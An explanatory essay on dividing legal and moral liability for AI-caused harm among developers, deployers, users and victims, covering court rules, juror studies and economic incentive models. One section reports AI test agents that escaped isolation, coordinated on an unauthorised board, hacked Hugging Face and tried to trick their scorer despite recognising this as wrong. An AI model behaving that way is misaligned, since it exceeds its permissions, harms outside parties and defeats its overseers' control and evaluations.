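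The reply still leaves some cases in which everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm. Nobody is to blame in those cases, but the same is true of many accidents that don't involve learning machines. Matthias gives the example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and the 20-minute delay in radio signals. He says society bears the cost of these accidents in ways that include taxes and insurance. A legislature could instead make the manufacturer pay, since liability doesn't require fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes a gap in blame look like a gap in compensation too.

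The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes a more ordinary difficulty: the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible for what. Better records can help with that, but they wouldn't help with Matthias's problem, in which everyone knows what happened and still nobody had control.

### California's AB 316

A company could turn Matthias's argument into a legal defence by saying that the AI acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some AI developers have tried this. California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars this defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

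The law, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers all three parties in the dosing example. They may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused" the harm. This rule presupposes that AI can be a cause.

The California bill doesn't make anybody liable by itself, and it leaves other defences open. According to a California Legislature analysis, the state senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which ones. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A software company could therefore argue, for example, that a clinic was careless to switch off an alarm. It presumably couldn't ask jurors to assign a percentage of the fault to the model, because a model isn't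 a legal person.

Defendants may be able to revive some of the barred argument through the foreseeability defence, because "the model acted autonomously" and "nobody could have predicted what the model would do" can describe the same event. Much depends on how precisely a court expects the defendant to have foreseen the harm. If the developer had to foresee this wrong dose on this day, almost every AI accident would be unforeseeable, but if it only had to foresee that the model would sometimes get units wrong, the patient's injury was easy to foresee. AB 316 does not settle which standard applies.

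### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, that the wrong person would be blamed. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human nearest to an automated system takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the companies behind it.

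The nurse at the original clinic could easily end up in this position. The nurse approved the dose and is the obvious person to blame, but could not have spotted the error by reading the dose while the alarm was off. In the variant, the nurse could have caught the mistake, so blaming the nurse is more reasonable. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Tempe crash, is a mixed case, because Uber had removed other safeguards but an attentive operator could still have responded in time. People who could have prevented a harm but carelessly didn't are not excused because they were the nearest human.

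### What mock jurors did with the AI's share

Real verdict forms don't list the AI system, so they can't show whether jurors would have blamed it or who took the blame instead. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 US participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They registered their research questions in advance and taught participants a simplified definition of fault, under which conduct had to be careless, be a but-for cause of the harm, and make that kind of harm foreseeable.

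Each participant judged two of four invented cases. Each case involved a $100,000 loss, a victim, an AI user, and a company that had both developed and deployed the AI. The table gives the percentage of answers that assigned some fault to the AI itself.

| Case | What happened | Blamed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, one of them with AI, and shared them online. A scammer used one to trick her husband into paying a ransom. | 15.6% |
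| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, ignored its advice to see a doctor, and also fasted because a friend suggested it. The fasting damaged his kidneys. | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel. The company trained its AI on the file, and the AI later reproduced long excerpts. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI to speed up a website. It deleted another business's data from the server they shared. | 37.1% |

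The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. In the second, Nguyen and colleagues told them that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and divided the fault once more while a calculator showed who would owe what.

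About 36 percent of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. This was much more common in the manuscript and data cases, where the company's AI had clearly contributed to the harm. One participant gave the AI 65 percent of the fault for deleting business data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 percent but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Blaming the AI had little to do with thinking of AI as human. People who believed that the AI systems they used could plan or feel pain gave the AI only slightly more fault, and that difference could have been due to chance.

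Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user instead of the company. How often this happened depends on where one thinks the blame should have gone. In the manuscript case, three participants started with the same division of blame and then changed it in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
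| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant 167, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Participant 099, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Participant 033, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

Participant 167 gave the AI's whole share to the company. Participant 099 raised everyone else's share in proportion. Participant 033 gave more to the victim and the user and reduced the company's share.

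If the company should take all the blame the AI would have borne, participants 099 and 033 both let blame leak, as did 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, or 73 percent. The blame went to the user alone in 31 answers, to the victim alone in 23, and to both in 17. If raising everyone's share in proportion is acceptable, only participant 033 let blame leak, and the total falls to 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent, leaving out two answers that had given the AI all the fault. The two percentages differ because they assume different things about what the company owes, so the gap between them is not a margin of error.

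Nguyen and colleagues use the proportional measure because American courts that reassign an insolvent defendant's share usually divide it that way. The comparison is imperfect because an insolvent defendant is a separate wrongdoer, while the AI in these cases was the company's own product. The 73 percent figure is therefore more relevant to anyone who thinks companies should answer for their products. But nobody had told the participants to take that view, and scaling up the remaining shares is a sensible response when one option disappears. Both figures also count answers without measuring how much blame leaked in each.

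The 27 percent is better evidence for something like a moral crumple zone, because those participants treated the victim or the user worse than simple rescaling would have. But no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may just have changed their minds. Others may have blamed the AI only because the form offered it as an option. One company was both developer and deployer, so the results also can't show which role jurors would rather blame.

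### Sharp cut-offs

In the last phase, a third of the participants formed a comparison group that learned only rules under which payments rise gradually with fault. Each of the others learned one of four rules with a sharp cut-off. Two of these rules could leave the victim with nothing, one if the victim had any fault and the other if the victim's share was 50 percent or more. The other two made the company liable for all the recoverable damages, one if it had any fault and the other if its share was at least 51 percent. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that participants would shift the percentages of fault they assigned across these cut-offs to help the victim.

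Among participants who had learned a cut-off rule, only 10 of 258 answers crossed the line, and nine of those helped the victim. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 answers crossed a line the participants didn't know about. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they raised the proportion of answers on the victim's side of the line by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

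The participants who crossed the cut-off did not admit that money had influenced them. One reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, calling this "a small adjustment" and otherwise repeating the same reasons. Another raised the company's share from 10 to 51 percent, exactly the cut-off, by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which nothing in the case suggested. A judge could not have told from either explanation what had prompted the change.

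These results don't show that real jurors ignore cut-offs. The groups were small, so the effect of the 51 percent rule for companies could have been anything from a drop of 1.3 points to a rise of 14.9. The screen also reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged them to be consistent. All the participants had university degrees, and they decided alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or having to persuade other jurors. Evidence from actual trials, where jurors were deciding about real money, suggests that they do respond to cut-offs. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim's fault above 50 percent in states where doing so barred recovery, though those states may differ in other ways.

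Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, because jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. Their experiment only modestly supports this conclusion. The rule would protect a victim when the AI's share of the fault shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts to the victim.

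### Rating the AI, the user and the developer

Jurors have to divide 100 percent of the fault, so it is hard to tell whether they blame one party less or another more. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) avoided this by asking people to rate each party separately from 0 to 100. They ran five online studies with participants from the UK and the US. In every version of their story, somebody loses money because a person or an AI hacks into bank accounts.

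The table gives the average ratings for how far each party caused the loss in four of the studies.

| Study and participants | What happens | Ratings as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, 50 people | A user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts | AI 80, user 42 |
| Study 2, about 160 people | The user tells the AI to hack the accounts | AI 62, user 82 |
| | The user asks for money, and the AI chooses the method | AI 80, user 51 |
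| | The AI chooses both the goal and the method | AI 78, user 48 |
| Study 3, 160 people | The AI tells a person to hack the accounts | AI 57, person 83 |
| | The AI asks for money, and the person chooses the method | AI under 30, person over 90 |
| Study 5, 160 people | As in study 1, but the AI consists of a language model that plans and a tool that acts | Model 69, tool 78, user 25 |

People evidently cared about who had decided to break the law. The AI's rating rose when it chose the method, but letting it choose the goal as well made no further difference. People also rated a human higher than an AI in the same role. For example, a person who carried out an order to hack the accounts scored 83, compared with 62 for an AI.

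The remaining study added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, the developer never ran the tests, and the user asked only for money. The 159 people in the final sample rated the developer as a major cause in both versions, although it was far removed from the hacking. They did not judge the developer significantly more harshly for ignoring the test results than for never running the tests.

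Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The user's ratings fell most clearly in the version where the user had asked only for money. That version also said the user had left the AI unsupervised, which the earlier story did not, so the lower rating is more striking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Carro and Lagnado compared groups recruited for separate studies. The participants who read about the developer averaged 46 years old, and those in the earlier group averaged about 38.

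The user's rating as a cause also fell from 51 to 25 when the story described the AI as two components, although the user's actions were the same. If jurors react similarly, a nurse's lawyer has reason to want the developer in court, and describing the AI as a complicated system could also help the nurse. These judgments share a problem with the Shapley value, whose results depend on how many parties someone counts.

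The exact ratings may not apply to the dosing example, because hacking bank accounts is plainly wrong, while a conversion error is a mistake. Research on people's reactions to AI is also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study in which people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both had erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. They also cite research in which people held both users and developers responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. The public, like the law, may distinguish between who is to blame and who should pay.

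### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody at OpenAI had ordered it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards and had meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet, but they communicated with each other and got online. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot" and said that AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

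Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

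The agents' written reasoning also showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A person who wrote such things and then carried on would be seriously at fault. But the agents' reasoning does not create a legal duty for them or provide any money for Hugging Face. It is more useful as evidence about OpenAI, which could have used a monitoring system to read the reasoning and stop the agents. OpenAI now says it will spend much more on such monitoring.

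This is close to the situation Matthias described, because nobody at OpenAI chose the target or knew about the attack while it was happening. It is also simpler than the dosing example, because OpenAI developed the models, deployed them and ran the tests, so there was no separate deployer or operator to take the agents' share of the fault.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

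OpenAI's account supports part of this claim. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, then made repairs and restarted the tests. The leaders responsible for that response did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also found that a training run had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models. Somebody at the company had therefore seen similar behaviour weeks earlier, even if nobody expected an attack on another business. This is strong evidence of foreseeability if the legal standard requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. California's case would be much weaker if it had to show that OpenAI could have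 predicted this particular attack.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It said that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. But if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. The reply would better support an argument that OpenAI had been as careful as other developers.

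The independent investigation can't settle whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care, because it didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary. Its findings are much more informative about what the agents did, since the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand transcripts.

California's suit may not settle how to divide the fault either, because neither its claims nor the remedies it seeks require a jury to assign percentages. The suit relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, and seeks civil penalties and repayment of money that people lost. It also asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

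If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for its own losses and California law applied, AB 316 would stop OpenAI from defending itself on the ground that the agents had acted autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable, or that Hugging Face had been careless about security. If jurors accepted the second argument, they would divide the fault between the two companies and assign none to the 700 agents.

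## How a split changes the care each party takes

California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. The prospect of paying damages can also lead a company to change its practices, without an order, if it knows in advance roughly what carelessness would cost it. Economists usually judge liability rules by whether they lead each party to take the precautions that are worth their cost, and mostly leave aside whether the payments are fair. Joint liability, for example, changes how careful potential defendants are beforehand. Kornhauser (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*, recalls that lawyers once missed this effect and thought joint liability mattered only because it determined who bore the risk of a defendant's insolvency and who had to collect the money.

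### Why fixed shares fail

Suppose a developer sells an AI system to a deployer, and a serious failure would cost one of the deployer's customers $400,000. The developer could spend $10,000 a year on testing, and the deployer could spend the same amount on an alarm. Each precaution lowers the yearly chance of a failure by four percentage points. The expected yearly harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by $400,000.

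| Precautions | Chance of failure | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| One | 6 percent | $24,000 | $10,000 | $34,000 |
| Both | 2 percent | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |

Both precautions are worth taking, because each costs $10,000 and prevents $16,000 of expected harm. Suppose the two companies must pay for every failure in fixed shares, however careful they were. With a 50-50 split, testing saves the developer only half of the $16,000, or $8,000, so the developer doesn't test. For the same reason, the deployer doesn't install the alarm. With a 70-30 split, testing saves the developer $11,200, so it tests, but the alarm would save the deployer only $4,800, so the deployer still doesn't install it.

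A company will take a $10,000 precaution that reduces losses by $16,000 only if it bears at least 62.5 percent of the loss. For both companies to act, their shares would have to add up to at least 125 percent. Fixed shares can work when precautions are cheap enough. If each cost $7,000, a company would need to bear only 43.75 percent of the loss, so an equal split would be enough.

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a general version of this result. If a team divides its whole output among its members, and each share depends only on the total, no division will lead everyone to work as hard as would be best for the team. Rasmusen (1987) explains that someone who slacks off gets the full benefit of the reduced effort, while everyone shares the resulting drop in output. The same problem arises when people share a loss.

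In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border argues that when people can adjust their effort by small amounts, each will do enough only if they receive the whole of any extra dollar their effort produces. Two people can't both receive all of it, because their shares add up to one dollar. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only sharing rules that change smoothly, but the theorem also holds for rules with sudden jumps. Two companies that could adjust their care by small amounts would therefore take enough care only if each bore 100 percent of any extra loss, or 200 percent between them. The example needs only 125 percent because its precautions are all-or-nothing and worth well over their cost.

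Holmstrom's solution was to let someone outside the team run a scheme in which the payments don't balance. For accidents, this could mean that defendants together pay more than the victim lost, as Tesla would if the punitive damages in *Benavides* are upheld on appeal. Rasmusen found that the theorem can also fail when team members dislike risk.

Basing each party's share on its contribution doesn't necessarily help. Kornhauser and Revesz consider two firms that dump waste at the same site and pay for the damage in proportion to the amount each dumped. Suppose the damage in dollars is the square of the total number of units dumped. If each firm dumps 10 units, the damage is $400 and each pays $200. If one firm dumps an eleventh unit, the damage rises by $41 to $441, but that firm's bill rises by only $31. The other firm pays the remaining $10, though it dumped no more than before. Because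 neither firm pays for all the damage it adds, both dump too much.

Kornhauser and Revesz credit Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson with an alternative in which each firm pays for the damage that its own waste adds. An eleventh unit would then cost the firm the full $41. But with 10 units each, each firm would owe $300, so together they would pay $600 for $400 of damage.

### How a negligence rule can escape the problem

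Holmstrom's theorem applies to rules based only on the result, but courts can also consider what people did. Suppose each company in the first example pays only if it failed to take its precaution. If only one company is at fault, it pays for the whole loss. If both are at fault, the developer pays 90 percent and the deployer 10 percent. The table shows each company's expected total spending on precautions and damages.

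| | Deployer installs the alarm | Deployer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Developer $10,000, deployer $10,000 | Developer $10,000, deployer $24,000 |
| Developer doesn't test | Developer $24,000, deployer $10,000 | Developer $36,000, deployer $4,000 |

The deployer would do best if both were careless, since it would expect to pay only $4,000. But the developer would then expect to pay $36,000, which it could reduce to $10,000 by testing. Once the developer tests, the deployer alone is at fault and expects to pay $24,000, so it installs the alarm. Both companies then take care, which is a Nash equilibrium because neither can save money by changing only its own choice.

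Any other split would give the same result as 90-10. Two careless companies owe $40,000 between them, and each could have taken its own precaution for $10,000. However a court divides the $40,000, at least one company will owe more than its precaution would have cost. Kornhauser and Revesz prove this more generally for joint and several liability. If their conditions hold, the choice between assigning 30 and 50 percent of the fault to the clinic in the dosing example may matter a great deal for fairness but not for safety.

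Those conditions are demanding. The court must require exactly the level of care that is best for society, the defendants must be able to pay, and the victim must sue both in the same case without anyone settling. If only one party is at fault, it must also pay for all the extra harm it caused. Kornhauser and Revesz argue that several liability fails this last condition, because a careless firm would pay only in proportion to its share of the waste, and the victim could not recover the careful firm's share.

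That objection applies only if a court gives a careful party a share. If the court compares only fault, a party that is alone at fault has 100 percent of it and owes the full loss, even under several liability. The problem returns when a careful developer is strictly liable for a defect. Suppose a court assigns that developer 60 percent and the careless deployer 40 percent. Without the alarm, the deployer expects to pay 40 percent of $24,000, or $9,600. That is less than the alarm costs, so strict liability for the developer has made the deployer less careful.

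### When courts misjudge due care

Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, also study what happens when the legal standard differs from the best level of care. The two-company example shows several ways this can go wrong.

If the court wrongly thinks that a reasonable deployer doesn't need an alarm, the deployer saves $10,000 and its customers bear another $16,000 of expected harm. If the court asks for slightly too much, a company may waste money to avoid being at fault. Suppose both companies have taken their precautions, and the court also expects the deployer to make a $6,000 check that prevents only $4,000 of expected harm. A deployer that skipped the check would be the only one at fault and might owe the whole loss after any failure. Without the check, that loss is an expected $8,000, so the deployer pays for the check. It would have no reason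 to pay if the court limited damages to the $4,000 of expected harm that the check would have prevented.

A standard that nobody can meet is worse, because both companies are always at fault. If the court then divides every loss equally, the fixed-share problem returns and neither company acts. Jurors can avoid this by basing the percentages on conduct. Suppose they assign 25 percent to a company that took its precaution and 75 percent to one that didn't, and divide the loss equally if both behaved alike. If both are careless, each expects to pay $20,000. One company can reduce its total cost, including the precaution, to $16,000 by acting. The other then expects to pay $18,000 in damages if it remains careless, or $14,000 in total if it acts too, so both take care. Comparative fault can therefore encourage care even when nobody meets the standard, but only if jurors notice the difference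 in conduct and give it enough weight.

Courts can also get the facts wrong. If victims can prove only one time in three that the developer skipped its tests, the developer's expected liability when it alone is at fault falls from $24,000 to $8,000, and skipping the tests saves it money. This is a serious risk with AI because the developer usually holds the test records.

Friedman (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame*, concludes that traditional negligence rules give everyone efficient incentives only under "unrealistically ideal conditions". Friedman would instead divide liability according to how much each party's actions raised the chance of the accident. This would make the sharp line between careful and careless conduct less important, but a court would need good estimates of those increases.

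### When the but-for test protects careless parties

Even a court that knows exactly what everyone did can create bad incentives if it holds each party liable only for the harm that party could have prevented by taking care. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, show this with two firms that can pollute a river. If one firm pollutes, 70 fish die, and if both do, 100 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money, and each firm can prevent its own pollution for 49 units. Preventing both firms' pollution costs 98 and saves 100, so it is worth doing.

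If one firm keeps its waste out of the river, the other would owe 70 for polluting, so it prefers to spend 49 to keep its own waste out. Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that careful behaviour is always stable in this way under the but-for test, and many economists concluded that overdetermined harm didn't call for a different test. Lando and Schweizer point out that careless behaviour can be stable too. If both firms pollute, each can say that 70 fish would have died anyway. Each then owes 30, less than the 49 it would spend on care, so both carry on polluting and the fish's owner receives 60 for a loss of 100.

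This can happen when a second lapse adds less harm than the first, as with the river, but not when it adds more. In the variant of the dosing example where either safeguard would have stopped the dose, one lapse does no harm and a second lets the dose through, so each careless party can be liable for all the harm.

The danger is greater at the original clinic, which needed both safeguards. Suppose the developer has been careful, but the model's occasional errors still cause $30,000 of expected harm a year unless the alarm is on and the nurse is attentive. Keeping the alarm on costs the clinic $5,000, and being attentive costs the nurse $5,000 in time. If both are careless, neither owes anything under the but-for test, so neither has a reason to start taking care alone.

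Lando and Schweizer's solution, which they call the compensation principle, is to make the careless parties together always pay for all the extra harm. Every stable outcome is then efficient. Suppose the clinic and the nurse each owe half of the $30,000. The clinic can avoid its $15,000 by spending $5,000 on the alarm, even though this won't yet protect any patients. The nurse is then the only one at fault, owes the whole $30,000, and so starts paying attention.

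An equal split is only one way to give the parties a reason to be careful. The NESS test and the Shapley value both work if the parties choose at the same time, and so does joint liability for all the harm the parties caused together. A court could even hold one careless party liable for all of it. The Louisiana verdict against the carpenter who didn't read the fireplace instructions was hard to justify as a finding about causation, but it still gave somebody a reason to be careful.

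Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test partly because of cases in which one mistake cancels another. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that would kill the patient, and a nurse forgets to give it. The patient lives but suffers a setback from the lack of treatment. Suppose death would be a loss of 10 and the setback is a loss of 1. Under the NESS test, as they apply it, the nurse pays for the setback and the doctor pays nothing. The Shapley calculation gives the doctor 5 and the nurse minus 4. Since liability can't be negative and the patient lost only 1, the doctor would pay 1. The doctor, who made the dangerous mistake, then pays something, but 1 is a weak deterrent against a mistake that could have caused a loss of 10.

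It is uncertain how often careless parties protect each other in practice. When accidents are rare and the risks are not closely linked, a firm can't count on another party's lapse coinciding with its own. That is less reassuring for the clinic, because if the alarm is always off and the nurse never reads the doses, the two lapses will coincide at every error. Lando and Schweizer also cite an experiment with a similar choice, in which most people first chose the option corresponding to carelessness and moved away from it only over repeated rounds.

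They do not analyse in depth what happens when the second party knows what the first has done, but they suggest that holding the first party liable may then be enough. In the dosing example, that party would be the clinic, as under Wright's revised rule for failed safeguards.

### Defendants who can't pay

A company can lose no more than it has. In the first example, a failure causes a $400,000 loss, but a deployer with only $100,000 can lose only that much. If it skips the alarm and the developer tests, the chance of a failure is 6 percent, so the deployer expects to lose $6,000. The alarm costs $10,000, so the deployer would skip it. Joint liability doesn't protect the victim in this case, because the developer is not at fault.

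One party's lack of money can also make the other less careful. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect and show that it can occur under joint liability. Suppose the deployer has no money and a system will certainly cause damage, which the developer can reduce from $400,000 to $240,000 by taking a precaution. Both companies are strictly liable, and under several liability each would owe half the damages. The table shows how much the developer saves in damages by taking the precaution.

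| Most the developer can pay | Saving under joint liability | Saving under several liability |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| $1 million | $160,000 | $80,000 |

Under joint liability, the poorer developer loses its $200,000 whether the damage is $400,000 or $240,000, so it has no reason to reduce the damage. Under several liability, reducing the damage cuts its bill from $200,000 to $120,000. The richer developer has more reason to act under joint liability, because only that rule makes it count the full $160,000 of harm it could prevent. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is always better, because which is better depends on how much the defendants can pay.

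Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, study two firms that resemble a developer and a deployer. A supplier decides how much to spend on making a technology reliable, and an industrial firm buys it and decides how carefully to use it. Both are strictly liable. Neither can pay for the whole damage alone, but together they can.

In this model, the firm using the technology takes too little care however liability is divided, because it never bears the whole loss. A monopoly supplier invests enough even with the smallest possible share of the liability, because it can raise its price by the full amount that better technology saves the customer in expected damages. A supplier with many competitors can't charge as much for reliability, so it needs a larger share of the liability to invest enough.

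Jacob and Lovat work through a case with damage of 1,400, in which the supplier can pay up to 1,000 and its customer up to 1,300. The supplier must therefore pay at least 100 and the customer at least 400, which leaves 900 to divide. Under the best division, given the competition they assume, the supplier pays 687.7 and the customer 712.3, close to half each. More competition would raise the supplier's payment.

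Jacob and Lovat's result challenges the assumption that a powerful developer should always bear more responsibility. But it holds only if customers can recognise a more reliable system and will pay extra for it. A hospital that can't tell which of two models makes fewer conversion errors won't pay extra for the better one, and a monopolist would then have little reason to improve its model. They also assume that research always succeeds, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

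### Insurance and contracts

Insurance can make a company careless even when the company could afford to pay for the harm itself. If an insurer covers all the deployer's liability for a premium that doesn't depend on its precautions, the alarm saves the deployer nothing. The insurer could instead charge customers without an alarm at least $10,000 more, or make the deployer pay the first part of each claim. If the developer is careful and the chance of failure is 6 percent, the deployer would have to pay about the first $167,000 for the alarm to be worth buying.

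Insurance can lead a company with few assets to take more care. An uninsured deployer that has $100,000 but might owe $400,000 ignores the $300,000 it couldn't pay. Its insurer would have to pay that money, and so has a reason to demand an alarm. This is an argument for compulsory insurance, provided that insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) treats it as an open question whether the law should require insurance for risks as new as those of AI.

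Contracts that shift losses from one party to another make the protected party less careful. If the deployer agrees to indemnify the developer against all claims, the developer no longer expects to lose anything by skipping its tests. The deployer, which would now bear an expected $24,000 in damages from the developer's carelessness, should be willing to pay $10,000 for the testing. If the deployer can check that the developer ran the tests, a contract can lead to the same precautions as a good liability rule.

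Li and colleagues accept that companies with full information and no bargaining costs could divide risks efficiently on their own. But they note that firms in an AI supply chain know different things, and that many victims have no contract with any of them. If the deployer can't verify the developer's testing, the developer takes less care.

### Losses when nobody was careless

When both companies in the first example take their precautions, $8,000 of expected harm remains each year. Economists call this the residual loss. Under a negligence rule the victims bear it, since nobody was at fault.

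Who bears the residual loss affects how much people use a system as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose the deployer could earn another $5,000 by doubling its use of the AI, which would double the remaining expected harm from $8,000 to $16,000. A deployer that pays nothing for this harm will go ahead, even though it adds $8,000 of expected harm for $5,000 of profit. A court can find out whether an alarm was on, but it would struggle to decide how many customers a careful company should have served. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) gives the example that a person who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as one who drives 1,000.

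Legal systems usually put the whole residual loss on either the injurer or the victim. Carbonara and colleagues argue that careful parties should sometimes share it, an idea that Hugo Grotius and Samuel Pufendorf defended in the 17th century. If only careful parties can share the loss, sharing need not weaken the incentive to take care, which was an objection economists used to raise. If the developer and the deployer were both careful and each bore half of the $8,000, each would expect to spend $14,000 in total. A party that became the only careless one would expect to lose $24,000, so both would still take their precautions. Sharing also spreads the risk without the drop in care that ordinary liability insurance can cause.

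*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule for harm from the decisions of robots that a person still partly controls. Careless operators and victims would bear the losses they cause. If both had been careful, the manufacturer would pay for the whole loss, called the residual loss, even if the robot had no defect.

The main reason to make manufacturers pay for the remaining accidents is to encourage safety research. Courts can rarely tell whether a manufacturer should have invented something safer, but a manufacturer that pays for these accidents can weigh their cost against the cost of research. In Guerra and colleagues' model, doubling research spending halves the expected harm. If $5 million of research leaves $20 million of expected harm, the total is $25 million. Spending $10 million leaves $10 million of harm and lowers the total to $20 million, while spending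 $20 million leaves $5 million of harm and raises the total back to $25 million. A manufacturer that bears both costs will choose to spend $10 million, which is also best for society.

The operator could still use the robot too much, because a careful operator would pay nothing for accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers charge for each use an amount equal to the expected liability it creates. In the earlier example, doubling the AI's use would then cost the deployer another $8,000, so the deployer would not double it for a profit of $5,000. Software can record its own use, so the charge is practical. Victims who have no contract with the operator may still expose themselves to the robot too often, which Guerra and colleagues accept as a flaw in the rule.

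A more serious weakness is that the manufacturer pays under this rule only if operators are careful. In the model, operators are always careful because the law gives them good reason to be. If many operators are predictably inattentive, the manufacturer will avoid much of the cost and have less reason to invest in safety. Product liability could still cover bugs like the dosing model's conversion error, but not every system that behaves badly in a situation nobody foresaw. The manufacturer would also have a strong reason to record the operator's mistakes. Those records could encourage care, but they could also help the manufacturer shift blame onto somebody who had little chance of preventing the accident.

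### Operators who relax

An operator may become less careful because a system seems safe. Some of this is sensible, and in Guerra and colleagues' model, the safer the robot, the less human care is worth taking. Suppose a clinic has a nurse check a model's output, which costs $10,000 a year in time and catches half of the errors. If the errors would otherwise cause $40,000 of expected harm a year, the checks prevent $20,000. If an update then cuts errors by 90%, the checks prevent only $2,000, and the clinic should use the nurse's time for something else.

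The nurse may relax too much and skip checks that would still prevent $15,000 of harm, believing errors are ten times rarer when they have fallen by only a quarter. Giving the nurse a larger share of the liability may not help, because someone who underestimates the chance of an error also underestimates the chance of having to pay for one. As the Tempe investigators recognised, much inattention doesn't come from weighing costs, and the threat of a larger bill doesn't change that.

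The operator becomes less careful first, and the companies may then become less careful too. If Uber could have expected courts to put most of the loss on the person in the driver's seat, it would have had less reason to pay for a second employee or a camera to detect inattention.

Li and colleagues argue that the more a system does by itself, the fewer decisions its user makes, so placing heavy liability on the user prevents fewer accidents. They would therefore apply different rules to different parties. Developers would be strictly liable for risks that current science can predict, because they know most about the system and have the most influence over its design. The same rule would apply to "backend operators", such as cloud and data companies that keep a system running. "Frontend operators", who decide when and how to use it, would usually be liable only for fault, but they would be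 strictly liable if their use of the system could cause very serious harm and they had substantial control over it.

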